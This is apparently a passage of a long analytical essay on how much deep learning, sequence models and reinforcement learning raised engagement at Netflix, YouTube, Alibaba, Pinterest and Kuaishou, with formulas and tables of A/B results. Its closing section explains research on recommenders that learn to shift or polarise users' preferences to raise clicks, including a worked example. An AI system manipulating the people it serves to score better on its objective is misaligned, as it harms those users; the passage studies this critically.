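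If a row accounts for 10% of plays and Netflix removes it, most of the people who used it will play something from another row, and total viewing might fall by 1%. The same reasoning applies to the recommender as a whole. An estimate of its effect has to account for what people would do with a different recommender. The 16% loss under random recommendations does this, unlike the 80% figure.

### What two months of engineering added in 2025

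The holdback reported by Aridor and colleagues measures progress directly, without relying on a model of how people choose. The improvements that Netflix withheld from the control group in early 2025 were routine. Engineers changed the ranking model's architecture and training, adjusted the weight it gave to plays, viewing time and thumbs ratings, built specialised rankers for particular parts of the interface, and updated the models' input data. Netflix didn't introduce a new generation of recommender during the test.

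For somebody who watches on 20 days a month, the 0.21% gain in days with a play means about one extra day in two years. The effects, estimated separately for each week, were stable or rising over the 60 days.

The improved recommender also offered a wider range of titles. The concentration index fell by 5.7% for recommendations and by 1.2% for plays, as both moved from the most popular 5% of titles toward the next 45%. The share going to the least popular half of the catalogue barely changed. Plays per visit rose by 0.47%, and the share of first plays in a session that came from recommendations rose by 0.5%. Aridor and colleagues explain this with a model in which a recommender suggests a hit when it can't predict someone's taste well. As it gets better at predicting taste from limited data, it can replace some of those hits with moderately popular titles that people like more, and a few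 people who would have watched nothing watch those titles instead.

Subscribers with the improved system also completed 1.3% more titles. The gain was the same whether completion meant watching at least 15, 30 or 45 minutes on the first day (or the whole title, if it was shorter). They gave 0.57% more positive thumbs ratings, about half the 1.2% increase in titles they tried.

The average title did slightly worse. Subscribers were less likely to watch at least 30 minutes of a title they started, and a smaller share of titles received a positive thumb. Both declines were statistically significant. The changes in the 15-minute and 45-minute measures and in the ratio of positive to negative thumbs were close to zero.

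The average can fall even if nobody received worse recommendations. Suppose a subscriber used to watch four films a month that she liked a lot, and now watches the same four plus a fifth that she finds acceptable. Her average falls, although she has lost nothing. Aridor and colleagues found some support for this, since people in both groups liked and finished fewer of the titles they played later in the period than of those they played first. But when they tried to separate the extra titles from those people would have watched anyway, they couldn't tell whether match quality had risen or fallen. The result fits a better recommender, but it also shows that some of the extra viewing went to titles people cared less about, which matters for any claim that engagement measures benefit.

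### Ten years at the 2025 pace

Aridor and colleagues note that their 0.21% gain in two months is about 5% of the 4% that, by the structural estimate, separates the current system from matrix factorization. They don't discuss that the two figures imply different rates of progress. At the 2025 pace of 0.21% every two months, gains would compound to 1.0021⁶⁰ = 1.134, or about 13%, over ten years. The structural estimate implies a gain of only about 4% over roughly the same period.

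The two studies measure nearly the same thing, the share of days on which someone plays a title, so the units don't explain the difference. Netflix may have been improving its recommender faster in 2025 than before, perhaps because of newer sequence models. A total gain of 4% over the decade implies an average of about 0.07% every two months, a third of what the holdback found. But the changes in the holdback were ordinary ones, and if routine work adds 0.21% every two months, it is hard to see why the average would have been so much lower over a decade that included the arrival of deep learning. A single 60-day window can't show whether that period was typical.

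Another possibility is that the gains from separate periods can't simply be added together. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt describe two ways a test can exaggerate a gain. Existing members may respond to the novelty of titles that the old system never showed them, and a change to one part of the homepage may take viewing from another. The holdback deals fairly well with both problems. The effect didn't fade over eight weeks, and the researchers measured viewing across the whole service, so viewing that moved from one row to another wouldn't count as a gain.

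A third problem, which is harder to rule out, is that some engineering keeps a recommender up to date rather than making it permanently better. A ranker built for one part of the interface stops being useful when Netflix redesigns that part, and the frozen system may fall behind as the catalogue and product change. Each two-month comparison would then show a real gain, but part of it would be maintenance that later engineers have to repeat. Adding up sixty such gains would count the maintenance sixty times. The structural study avoids this problem because it runs the old method on the 2025 catalogue and homepage.

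The structural study may also miss some of the progress. It changes only which titles Netflix recommends, so it leaves out a decade of improvements to the Continue Watching row, search and the images that advertise each title. Its sample covers active American users over 35 days, which excludes anyone who had already cancelled because they couldn't find anything to watch. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt credit years of work on personalisation with reducing the monthly cancellation rate by several percentage points. The study simulates a single month's choices among people who stayed, so it can't measure that effect.

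These omissions probably don't account for the whole difference, though. If engagement rose by 13% over the decade, going back to the old system would cut it by about 12% (1 − 1/1.134), which is the same loss the model gives for showing every user the same popular titles. The 2015 recommender would then have been about as good as no personalisation, but Gomez-Uribe and Hunt report that its recommendations led to a play substantially more often than a popularity ranking did. The model could be understating every loss, including the 12% for popularity, but it would have to do so by a factor of about three to explain the difference.

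The most likely explanation is that two-month gains don't fully add up over time, perhaps combined with faster progress in recent years and some underestimation in the structural model. Netflix's recommenders did get better at raising engagement, and the improvement over ten years was probably a few percent. An increase of more than a tenth is possible but poorly supported. Neither study suggests that progress has stopped, since the frozen system in the holdback was recent and engineers still improved on it within weeks.

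People working for Netflix at the time wrote both papers. Five of the structural study's six authors held a financial stake in the company, and the sixth, Aridor, was a paid contractor. Two anonymous reviewers read the structural study before publication, but outsiders can't rerun either analysis on Netflix's data. Netflix has some interest in showing that its recommender is valuable and spreads attention across the catalogue, and both papers report that it does. However, the gains they report are small, and the holdback paper includes the falls in average match quality. Netflix runs holdbacks periodically, so it may already have the data to check whether gains of 0.21% accumulate, by adding up the results of consecutive tests and comparing the total with one long test. Aridor and colleagues report only the holdback from early 2025.

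## Did deep learning and sequence models raise engagement on other platforms?

Netflix probably gained a few percent in engagement from about ten years of work after matrix factorization. Other platforms have mostly published only the lifts from individual A/B tests in which a deep network or a sequence model replaced an older system.

### YouTube's two-stage recommender

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes the system that replaced matrix factorization at YouTube. The system uses two networks because YouTube has only tens of milliseconds to choose from millions of videos. A candidate network narrows the millions to a few hundred, and a ranking network orders those.

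The candidate network represents each video by a list of numbers called an embedding, 256 of them in the published experiments. It averages the embeddings of the last 50 videos a user watched, does the same for her last 50 searches, and adds facts such as her location, device and age. Several layers of computation turn all this into one list of 256 numbers, u, which represents the user at that moment. The probability that she watches video i next is

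P(i) = exp(u·vᵢ) / Σ exp(u·vⱼ)

where vᵢ is the embedding of video i, the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results, as matrix factorization does, and the sum runs over every video. During training, the computer takes a real viewing history, cuts it off at a random point, and adjusts the network to make the video that the user watched next more probable. In live use the bottom of the fraction is the same for every video, so the system only has to find the videos with the highest u·vᵢ, and fast search methods exist for that.

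YouTube's neural network replaced matrix factorization, which stores a fixed list of numbers for each user. The network calculates that list from the user's history and can use any other information about her. With no hidden layers, it performed much like matrix factorization. Adding layers and inputs made its predictions more accurate on data held back from training, until further additions stopped helping.

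The ranking network scores only a few hundred videos, so it can use hundreds of inputs for each one, such as how many videos the user has watched from the same channel. It predicts watch time, which YouTube had already adopted as its target before it moved to deep networks. The prediction uses a modified form of logistic regression, a method that normally learns the odds of a click, meaning clicks divided by non-clicks. YouTube weights each clicked example by the time the user spent watching and gives each unclicked example a weight of one. The odds become

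odds = (T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₖ) / (N − k)

where N is the number of times YouTube showed a video, k is the number of clicks and the T's are the watch times. Suppose YouTube shows video A 1,000 times and gets 20 clicks, each followed by five minutes of viewing. The weighted odds are 100/980, or 0.102, and the true average is 0.100 minutes per showing. Video B gets 50 clicks of one minute each, so its odds are 50/950, or 0.053, against a true average of 0.050. Ranking by clicks would put B first, and ranking by watch time puts A first. The approximation works because clicks are rare. As the blog post *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression* derives, the error is roughly the click rate itself, here 2% for A and 5% for B.

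Covington and colleagues tested the weighting offline by pairing videos a user had clicked with videos the same user had ignored. They measured the share of watch time that belonged to clicked videos the network had wrongly scored below the ignored ones. Training without the weights raised this error by 4.1%. *Tweedie Regression for Video Recommendation System* (2025) compares the weighting with a newer method that predicts viewing time directly, and reports that the newer method raised viewing time and revenue in an A/B test.

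The YouTube paper is among the best-known accounts of a deep recommender, but it gives no figure for the overall rise in engagement. Covington and colleagues write that their networks beat the earlier methods, and that adding the age of each training example as an input "dramatically" increased watch time on recently uploaded videos in A/B tests. Some of that increase may have come from older videos. They relied on live tests for final decisions because offline results didn't always match live ones.

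### Attention to past actions

Averaging a user's history loses information. *Deep Interest Network for Click-Through Rate Prediction* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a young mother who recently looked at a woolen coat, T-shirts, earrings, a tote bag, a leather handbag and a children's coat on one of Alibaba's shopping sites. A model that averages these six items gives each a weight of one sixth, whether the advertisement is for a handbag or a phone.

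The Deep Interest Network, which Alibaba built to choose advertisements, calculates a separate summary of the user's history for each candidate ad A:

summary(A) = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₙeₙ

The e's are the embeddings of the things she looked at. A small network computes each weight w from the embedding of that item and the embedding of the ad. For a handbag ad, the tote bag and the leather handbag might get weights of 0.8 and 0.9 and everything else 0.1, so the bags dominate the summary. For a children's hat ad, the children's coat would dominate. This weighting is called attention. Most attention methods force the weights to add up to 1, but Zhou and colleagues dropped that constraint so that the total could reflect how strong an interest is. A person whose history is 90% clothes may get a larger total for a T-shirt ad than for a phone ad.

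The Deep Interest Network uses the history but ignores its order. Zhou and colleagues also tried a recurrent network, which processes items one after another, and found no improvement, perhaps because shoppers jump between unrelated interests. *Deep Interest Evolution Network for Click-Through Rate Prediction* (2018) describes Alibaba's next version, which processes the history in order.

Pinterest went further with *TransAct* (Xia, Badani and colleagues, 2023), a transformer-based ranking component for its home feed, where people browse images called pins and save the ones they like. The component takes in each user's 100 most recent actions, with the time, the type of action and an embedding of the pin. It attaches the embedding of the candidate pin to every past action, so the transformer can compare them directly. The type of action mattered a lot. In offline tests, *TransAct* put 15%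 fewer pins that users would hide into the top three places than Pinterest's older ranker did. An earlier transformer from Alibaba, which did not distinguish between types of action, put slightly more there than the older ranker.

### The published lifts

The table also covers five other models. *Rethinking Personalized Ranking at Pinterest* (2022) describes a transformer that summarises a user's long-term interests. *Deep Context Interest Network for Click-Through Rate Prediction* (2023) extends Alibaba's attention model to account for the other items on the screen. *Deep Intention-Aware Network for Click-Through Rate Prediction* (2022) and *Collaborative Contrastive Network for Click-Through Rate Prediction* (2024) come from the shopping service Taobao, and *Deep Evolutional Instant Interest Network for CTR Prediction in Trigger-Induced Recommendation* (2024) comes from Alibaba.com. A dash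 in the table means no figure.

| Model and service | Baseline | Test length | Traffic share | Clicks or saves | Time | Purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, Alibaba ads | Deep network without attention | Almost a month | — | Click-through up to +10.0% | — | — |
| *Deep Interest Evolution Network*, Taobao ads | Base model | Five weeks | — | Click-through +20.7% | — | — |
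| *Rethinking Personalized Ranking at Pinterest* | — | — | — | Saves +7.5% | — | — |
| *Deep Intention-Aware Network*, Taobao | Earlier sequence model | 30 days | — | Click-through +4.74% | — | — |
| *Deep Context Interest Network*, ads | Deep Interest Network | Two weeks | — | Click-through +1.5% | — | — |
| Xia and colleagues, Pinterest home feed | Same ranker without recent actions | — | 1.5% of users in each group | Saves +11.0% | +2.0% | — |
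| *Collaborative Contrastive Network*, Taobao | — | During the Double 11 sale | — | Click-through +12.3% | — | Orders per user +12.7% |
| *Deep Evolutional Instant Interest Network*, Alibaba.com | Deployed attention model | — | — | — | — | Conversion rate +0.56% to +1.53% |

Only Pinterest reported time spent in its test, and it rose by less than a fifth as much as saves. Revenue can also rise less than clicks. In Zhou and colleagues' test, revenue per thousand ads shown rose by 3.8%, while click-through rose by up to 10.0%. The largest increase in purchases, 12.7% more orders on Taobao, came mostly from extra clicks, since the chance that a click led to a purchase rose by only 0.9%.

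The size of a lift depends heavily on the baseline. The 20.7% lift for Alibaba's 2018 model is relative to a base model, so it presumably includes gains that attention had already brought a year earlier. The 1.5% lift for the 2023 extension is relative to a model that already had attention. To judge from these numbers how fast recommenders were improving, a reader needs to know what each older system lacked.

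Pinterest's control group used a ranker with no record of recent actions, so the 2.0% reflects both new information and a new model. Offline results help separate the two. Xia and colleagues counted how many of the top three pins in each ranked batch the user had saved. Giving the old ranker a simple average of recent pins raised this score by 0.21%, while the full transformer component raised it by 9.40%. The information helped little until a model could use it well. But more complex models weren't always better, since two kinds of recurrent network scored worse than the simple average.

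Longer histories have brought further offline gains. *TransAct V2* (2025) extends Pinterest's model from recent actions to a user's lifelong history and reports a 13.31% improvement in the same kind of score over a common baseline, compared with 7.74% for the original. The new version therefore scores about 5% higher than the original (1.1331/1.0774).

A lift can also change after launch. When Pinterest stopped retraining its model, the gain in saves shrank over two weeks, so the company retrains it twice a week. When Pinterest gave the model to all users, Xia and colleagues saw a larger improvement than in the A/B test. They attribute this to a feedback loop in which people change their behaviour when the feed is more responsive, and the new behaviour becomes training data that improves the model. A launch to everyone leaves no control group unless the company withholds the model from some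 users, so this claim is harder to check than the A/B test result.

The model also reduced the number of broad topics each user saw by 2% to 3%, which Xia and colleagues feared would hurt long-term retention. They shrank this drop to about 1%, without reducing saves, by randomly hiding up to a day of each user's latest actions during training.

### When simple methods catch up

Academic researchers published many neural recommenders over the same years, and nearly all reported offline gains over older methods. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach checked these claims in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (2019). They collected 18 papers from four leading conferences between 2015 and 2018, asked the original researchers for any missing code or data, and could reproduce the results of only seven.

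They then compared these seven methods with much simpler ones. One simple method recommends items similar to those a user already likes, counting two items as similar if the same people chose both. The researchers tried 35 settings of each simple method on each dataset and kept the best. Six of the seven neural methods often did worse than at least one simple method. On one dataset of product reviews, a list of the most popular items, the same for everybody, beat both the neural method and the personalised simple ones.

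The seventh, a neural network called Mult-VAE, beat the simplest methods by 10% to 20%. But on Netflix ratings, a well-tuned linear model came close. Mult-VAE found 2.9% more of the relevant items in its top 20, and the two methods differed by 0.3% on the measure that the researchers had tuned them for.

A later, larger version of the study, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), found that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible neural ones.

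Most of the vanished gains came from how researchers set up the comparisons. They tuned their new method carefully and often gave little or no information about how they had tuned the older ones. Some chose when to stop training by looking at the test data, which inflates the score. In one case, the mix of popular and obscure items in the test set the researchers shared was very different from that in a random sample. The neural method found 50% more relevant items than the best simple method on that test set, but did worse than the simple methods on random splits. Weak comparisons also spread because later papers used a neural method as their baseline without checking whether it beat the simpler methods.

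A method called neural collaborative filtering had become one of those baselines. It replaces the multiplication in matrix factorization with a multilayer neural network that learns how to combine the user's numbers with the item's. Rendle, Krichene and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Collaborative Filtering vs. Matrix Factorization Revisited*, reran the original experiments with a properly tuned matrix factorization. It did better than the neural method, even though such a network can in principle approximate any function, including multiplication. The test mixes one item that a user chose with 100 random ones and counts how often the model ranks it in the top ten. On a set of film ratings, matrix factorization succeeded 72.9% of the time, compared with 70.9% for the neural method as rerun by Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues. On Pinterest data, the figures were 89.0% and 87.8%.

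Rendle and colleagues explain that a neural network able to represent multiplication does not necessarily learn it easily. In their experiments, learning it took a large network and a lot of data. They add that better tuning might improve the neural results and that results could differ on other datasets.

### What the dispute says about production systems

The dispute is about offline scores on public data, and most of it doesn't apply directly to the live tests in the table. An A/B test measures what randomly chosen users did after getting the new model, so its result can't be distorted by a faulty data split or by stopping training when the test score happens to peak.

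The failed methods also differ from the systems that companies run. Many of these methods learn mainly from a table of who chose what, often with a few hundred thousand entries. YouTube trained on hundreds of billions of examples and Pinterest on 3 billion, with information about context, recent actions and the content of each item. Rendle and colleagues say their result isn't a judgment on deep networks in general, because many successful ones use the same multiplication in their final step. YouTube's candidate network, for example, calculates the user's numbers with a deep network and then multiplies them by the video's. Rendle and colleagues add that a learned combination would take too much computation to search a large catalogue.

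However, the dispute raises a doubt about the size of the published lifts. An A/B test compares a new model with whatever the company was running, which may have been neglected. The gap might have been smaller if engineers had spent a year tuning the older system and giving it the same new information. Zhou and colleagues compared their model offline with logistic regression, which they describe as a weak baseline. Logistic regression's advantage over random guessing was 24% smaller than a plain deep network's on Alibaba's data, but only 1.6% smaller on a public set of film ratings. These results suggest that deep networks help much more in some settings than in others, though they don't show how a carefully tuned simple method would have done at Alibaba.

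YouTube's offline test with different numbers of layers is more reassuring. The deeper versions did better than the one without hidden layers, which was close to matrix factorization and had the same data.

### Launches that nobody writes about

Companies seldom publish failed tests, so the published record is biased upward even if every result is reported truthfully. Suppose many teams each test a change that truly adds 0.5%, and chance typically shifts a measurement by 0.5% in either direction. About one team in six would measure a lift above about 1%, the threshold for statistical significance, and the average lift among those teams would be about 1.25%, two and a half times the true gain. The largest platforms have less of this problem because they test on millions of people, and Pinterest's 11% is very unlikely to be luck.

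Companies can also be selective about which measures they publish. They can present a model as a success if it raised clicks but left time spent unchanged. Most of the tests in the table have no figure for time spent, and outsiders can't tell whether the companies measured it and found no change.

Papers on rival models sometimes report poor results that don't appear in a model's own paper. Taobao's Deep Intention-Aware Network raised click-through by 4.74% in the paper that introduced it. In the test that introduced the Collaborative Contrastive Network, the same model lowered click-through by 5.6% and orders per user by 1.5%, while the new model raised both by more than 12%. Both results could be correct, because the baselines may have differed and the later test ran during Taobao's biggest sale of the year, when people shop differently. The later team also had more reason to tune its own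 model than its rival's. Either way, someone who read only the original paper would expect a gain wherever Taobao used the model.

The effort needed to run these models is some evidence that the gains were real. Pinterest's new ranker needed 65 times as much computation as its predecessor, and the company had to redesign its serving software and move the model to graphics processors to keep it fast and affordable. A company would be unlikely to do this for a lift that disappeared after launch. Pinterest later used the component for search, related pins and notifications, where saves, clicks or opens rose by between 1.4% and 2.8%. These smaller gains are probably closer to what a typical deployment adds than the 11% on the home feed.

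## Did reinforcement learning recommenders raise engagement further?

The deep networks and sequence models at YouTube, Alibaba and Pinterest learned to predict how a user would respond to the next item. Their training did not account for what the user did afterwards. Reinforcement learning also credits each recommendation with later rewards, so it could in principle gain engagement that a next-item predictor misses.

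### From the next click to the long run

A reinforcement learning recommender treats the user's history and situation as a state s and each recommendation as an action a. After every action it receives a reward r, such as minutes watched, and the user moves to a new state. The recommender's policy, written π(a|s), is the probability that it recommends item a to a user in state s. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return

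R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0 only the next response matters.

Suppose people watch video A for five minutes and then other videos for five more, but watch video B for four minutes and then other videos for ten more. A next-item predictor picks A. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, and the later viewing counted as a single second step, A is worth 5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9.5 and B is worth 4 + 0.9 × 10 = 13, so the long-run recommender picks B. It would pick B for any γ above 0.2.

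### YouTube's REINFORCE recommender

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes the best-documented live system of this kind. The system was one of many components that proposed candidate videos at YouTube, which a separate model then ranked. A recurrent network turns the user's history into a list of numbers s, and each video a has its own list vₐ. The policy gives the video a score of s·vₐ and turns the scores into probabilities with the same formula as YouTube's earlier candidate network. The new system differs in its training, which uses an algorithm called REINFORCE. When a user watches a recommended video, the algorithm raises that video's score in proportion to R × (1 − π), where R is the sum of rewards over the next 4 to 10 hours and π is the video's probability under the policy. It lowers every other video's score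 in proportion to R times that other video's own probability. A video that nobody clicks earns zero reward. Videos that led to a lot of viewing therefore become more likely to be recommended.

This training rule assumes that the policy being trained chose the videos in the data. At YouTube, older versions of the policy and other recommenders had chosen most of them. If an old system showed a mediocre video very often, the video collected many small rewards, and the new policy learns to show it often too.

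Chen and colleagues demonstrated the problem with ten imaginary items, where item 1 earns a reward of 1, item 2 a reward of 2, and so on up to 10. The old policy shows item 1 with probability 10/55, item 2 with 9/55, and so on down to 1/55 for item 10. Without a correction, the new policy settles on showing each item in proportion to its reward times its probability under the old policy. Items 5 and 6 each get 13.6%, while item 10, the best, gets 4.5%. The average reward is 5.5, the same as picking at random.

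The correction multiplies each example by π/β, where π is the probability that the new policy shows the video and β is the probability that the old mixture of systems would have shown it. If π is 0.10, the example counts ten times when β is 0.01 and 0.2 times when β is 0.50. In the simulation, the corrected policy always picks item 10. YouTube couldn't record β directly, so a second output of the same network estimates it from the logs. Very large weights make training unstable, so the engineers capped them at e³, about 20.

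A second correction accounts for the fact that YouTube shows a page of videos rather than one. If the system draws K videos independently from the policy, the probability that a given video appears on the page is

α = 1 − (1 − π)^K

Training should raise α, the chance that a video appears on the page, rather than π, its probability in a single draw. Each update is therefore multiplied by the derivative of α with respect to π, which is K(1 − π)^(K−1). With K = 16, a video at π = 0.01 has only a 15% chance of appearing, and its multiplier is 16 × 0.99¹⁵ = 13.8. At π = 0.10 the chance is 81% and the multiplier falls to 16 × 0.9¹⁵ = 3.3. At π = 0.30 the video is almost certain to appear and the multiplier is 0.08, so training almost stops raising its probability and other good videos can gain probability. Without this multiplier, the policy tends to put nearly all its probability on a single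 best video. The derivation assumes that a user responds to at most one video on the page and that the videos don't affect one another's rewards.

Chen and colleagues tested these pieces one at a time on live traffic:

| Change | Time spent watching | Number of videos viewed |
|---|---|---|
| Training on data from some randomised recommendations | +0.07% | — |
| Weighting by π/β | No significant change | +0.53% |
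| Adding the top-K multiplier | +0.85% | −0.16% |

Each change became part of the control for the next test, so the lifts don't add up to a total, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also notes. Later tests support the largest lift. Setting K back to 1, which removes the multiplier, cut watch time by 0.66%, and loosening the cap on the weights from e³ to e⁵ cut it by 0.52%.

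The control and test models in each experiment used the same reward, so none of these gains came from optimizing over a longer horizon. The 0.07% came from exploration. One model trained on data from a 5% group of users who received partly random recommendations, and the comparison model trained on the same amount of data without randomness. The 0.85% came from fitting the training signal to the way YouTube displays videos. An engineer could make a similar correction in a system that optimized only for the next click. The paper doesn't compare the whole system with a next-video predictor, so it doesn't show how much reinforcement learning itself contributed to engagement on YouTube.

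*Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) describes another YouTube project, which targeted long-term value more directly. The method estimates each video's long-term value, multiplies it by the chance that the user picks that video from the page, and adds up the results to value the whole page. Live experiments on YouTube mainly showed that the method works at that scale.

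### Optimising for the user's return

YouTube's reward covers only a few hours. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes a recommender that Kuaishou, the Chinese video app, trained on whether people come back. Other models already predict eight responses to each candidate video, such as watch time, a like or a comment, and Kuaishou ranks the videos by a weighted sum of those predictions, much as X does. At each request, the new system sets the eight weights for that user, and the app shows the six videos with the highest totals.

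The system is trained to minimise the time between the end of one session and the start of the next, summed over future sessions with a discount factor of γ = 0.95, so the gap after the fifteenth session counts about half as much as the first. This signal is hard to learn from because the reward arrives hours or days late, people stay away for reasons unrelated to recommendations, and heavy users return soon whatever they see. Kuaishou therefore divides the actual gap by a predicted one and trains separate policies for heavy and light users. It also keeps watch time and interactions in the objective, with the same weight as return time, because learning from returns alone is slow.

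The live test compared this system with a standard automated search for good ranking weights. After about 100 days, users in the test group opened the app 0.450% more often, and the group had 0.2% more daily active users. Next-day retention was 0.053% higher and seven-day retention was 0.063% higher. Small changes in retention matter. In a simple model where the same number of new users arrives each day and everyone has an 80% chance of returning the next day, a 0.053% relative increase in that chance eventually raises the number of daily users by about 0.2%.

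The gaps between the groups grew slowly for 80 days and then sharply between days 80 and 100, and Cai and colleagues don't explain why. They write that the gains converged, but also that daily users and retention kept increasing. They publish no confidence intervals, only the rule of thumb that a 0.01% change in retention or a 0.1% change in daily users is statistically significant on such platforms.

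The live test changed the target, the horizon and the method of setting weights at once. A simulator helps to separate their effects. The researchers built it from Kuaishou's public logs, and its three parts predict a user's responses, when she leaves and on which of the next ten days she comes back.

| System in the simulator | Average days until return | Next-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| Automated search for weights | 2.036 | 0.587 |
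| Return-time learning, next return only (γ = 0) | 2.001 | 0.596 |
| Return-time learning, future returns too (γ = 0.9) | 1.961 | 0.601 |
| Full system | 1.892 | 0.618 |

Raising γ from 0 to 0.9 changes only the horizon, and accounts for 28% of the total fall in return time and 16% of the rise in retention. About half of each improvement came from the techniques that make the signal easier to learn from, such as dividing by the predicted gap. Even the γ = 0 version has a horizon well past the next click, since it credits a whole session with the return that follows. If the same proportions held on the live app, looking beyond the next return would explain less than a third of the 0.450%, though simulated users may not respond as real ones do.

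### Results from 2025 and 2026

Kuaishou later applied reinforcement learning to the long-term relationship between a viewer and a creator. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports a test on 20% of users in November and December 2024. Average watch time rose by 0.131%, daily time in the app by 0.083% and weekly retention by 0.021%. On a service with 400 million daily users, 0.021% is about 84,000 people, although the paper says that a 0.02% gain in retention reflects millions of additional active users.

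Pinterest has moved toward seeking long-run gains in engagement without reinforcement learning. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, argue that reinforcement learning needs a lot of interaction data, has to choose among an enormous number of items, and depends on rewards that may not carry over from the home feed to search. They instead looked for behaviour within a session that predicts whether someone will return, and trained the ordinary ranking models on that behaviour.

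The researchers studied people who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% became active at least three days a week for the next two weeks. These people differed from the rest in how they engaged rather than in how much they saw. Saving pins was associated with becoming more active, and so was following a chain from one pin to related pins, which the paper calls a "rabbit hole". Engaging lightly with many topics also appeared to be, but the relationship turned negative after the researchers adjusted for how many pins people had seen.

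The new training signal rewards a recommended pin for the saves, downloads and screenshots that follow it in the session, giving more weight to earlier ones. It also penalises pins that users open and abandon within a second. Wang and colleagues report consistent gains in engagement and retention in live tests, and Pinterest now uses the signals in its home feed, related pins, search and notifications. The gains come from a better training signal, with the longer horizon built into the labels. However, the evidence behind the choice of labels is observational. People who are growing fond of Pinterest will save more pins and return sooner, whether or not saving causes them to return.

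*Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports a related Pinterest test of a model that predicts whether people will return to pins they have saved. Over two months, with about 12 million users in each group, clicks on revisited pins rose by between 0.95% and 1.42%. This measures returns to particular pins, which are easier to increase than returns to the app.

Not all recent reinforcement learning recommenders are trained to optimise longer-term results. In Kuaishou's generative recommender OneRec, reinforcement learning mainly aligns recommendations with a separate ranking model, according to Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction*. Their own system does optimise whole listening sessions on a music service. It extends YouTube's correction, which used only the first recommendation's π/β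 weight, by multiplying the weights of several successive recommendations. Its estimated session rewards were higher than those of models trained to predict the next track, but the estimates came from logged data and a model of listeners' responses, without a live test.

### Comparison with ordinary upgrades

Kuaishou offers the fairest comparison because it has published results for both reinforcement learning and ordinary upgrades. Three of the ordinary upgrades changed how the app finds candidate videos. *Divide and Conquer* (2023) split that task into several smaller ones, *RecGPT* (2024) generated candidates with a model trained somewhat like ChatGPT, and *KuaiFormer* (2024) used a transformer. The fourth is the reranking change in *SWIM*.

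| Kuaishou system | Kind of change | Test length | Time | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | Reinforcement learning on return time | Over 100 days | — | Seven-day +0.063% |
| *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs* | Reinforcement learning on viewer–creator value | About two months | Watch time +0.131% | Weekly +0.021% |
| *KuaiFormer* | Candidate retrieval | One week | Watch time +0.126% to +0.411% | — |
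| *Divide and Conquer* | Candidate retrieval | Three days | App time +0.096% | — |
| *RecGPT* | Candidate retrieval | Five days | Watch time +0.017% | — |
| *SWIM* | Reranking | Seven days | App time +0.351% | Following week +0.048% |

The gains from reinforcement learning are about the same size as the others. The transformer and the reranker raised time spent more than the viewer–creator system did. The system built to bring people back raised retention by 0.063%, and a reranker raised it by 0.048% in a week-long test. The tests may have defined retention differently and run for different lengths of time, so the gap between those two figures is weak evidence that one system retains people better.

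The case for reinforcement learning is a little stronger for retention than for time spent. *ConAlign* (2026), on another Kuaishou system, says that retention is notoriously difficult to improve and that most algorithmic changes have negligible or negative effects on it. Cai and colleagues improved it with reinforcement learning and sustained the gain for months. But *ConAlign* also raised daily active users, by correcting training data that had hidden some of people's interests.

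YouTube's 0.85% lift is larger than any in the table, but it is for a different company and measure, and it came from a correction unrelated to how far ahead the system looks. So reinforcement learning has added to engagement at roughly the same pace as other engineering. No live result isolates a large gain from looking further ahead.

### When the optimiser changes what people want

If recommendations change people's tastes, a system that maximises future rewards can gain by making users easier to satisfy. This is less of a concern with a next-click predictor. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike introduced the term in the title for a learning system's effect on its own future inputs, such as when a feed shifts its readers' interests or drives some of them away. They found that a system trained only on immediate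 results can still learn to use such effects if an outer process keeps the versions that perform best over time. By the same logic, a company that runs long A/B tests and keeps the winners could select for preference change without anyone intending it.

Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh call the deliberate version "user tampering" in a 2021 paper, *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. They simulated a recommender that shows political posts to users whose views respond to what they see. It used Q-learning, which keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After each recommendation it moves the estimate toward

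r + γ × (the highest Q available in the next state)

so that rewards earned late in a session gradually raise the estimates for the early steps that made them possible. The system learned to polarise users with its first recommendations and then to show them posts that fitted their new views.

In an invented example, a user clicks on moderate posts 50% of the time and on partisan posts 40% of the time, but each partisan post she sees raises her chance of clicking on the next one by ten percentage points, up to 80%. A recommender that maximizes only the next click always shows her moderate posts and gets an average of five clicks from ten posts. A recommender that shows her only partisan posts gets an average of seven (0.4 + 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.7 + 6 × 0.8).

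Q-learning would also prefer moderate posts at first. But whenever it happened to show several partisan posts in a row, it would record the higher click rate at the end. The update rule would then pass that value back one step at a time, until the first partisan post had a higher estimated value than a moderate one. The outcome depends on how many posts ahead the system optimizes for. Over two posts, the partisan route gets 0.9 clicks and the moderate route gets 1.0. Over three posts, they tie at 1.5. Changing the user with partisan posts gets more clicks only over four or more posts.

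The simulation shows that an optimiser will change users' preferences if it can and if doing so increases engagement, but not that real people change this way, because the researchers wrote the rule for how views respond to posts. If repeated partisan posts bored my imaginary user and lowered her click rate, the same algorithm would avoid them. Not every change is harmful, either. A listener who comes to love jazz because a music service kept suggesting it has also become easier to satisfy, and she may be glad of the change.

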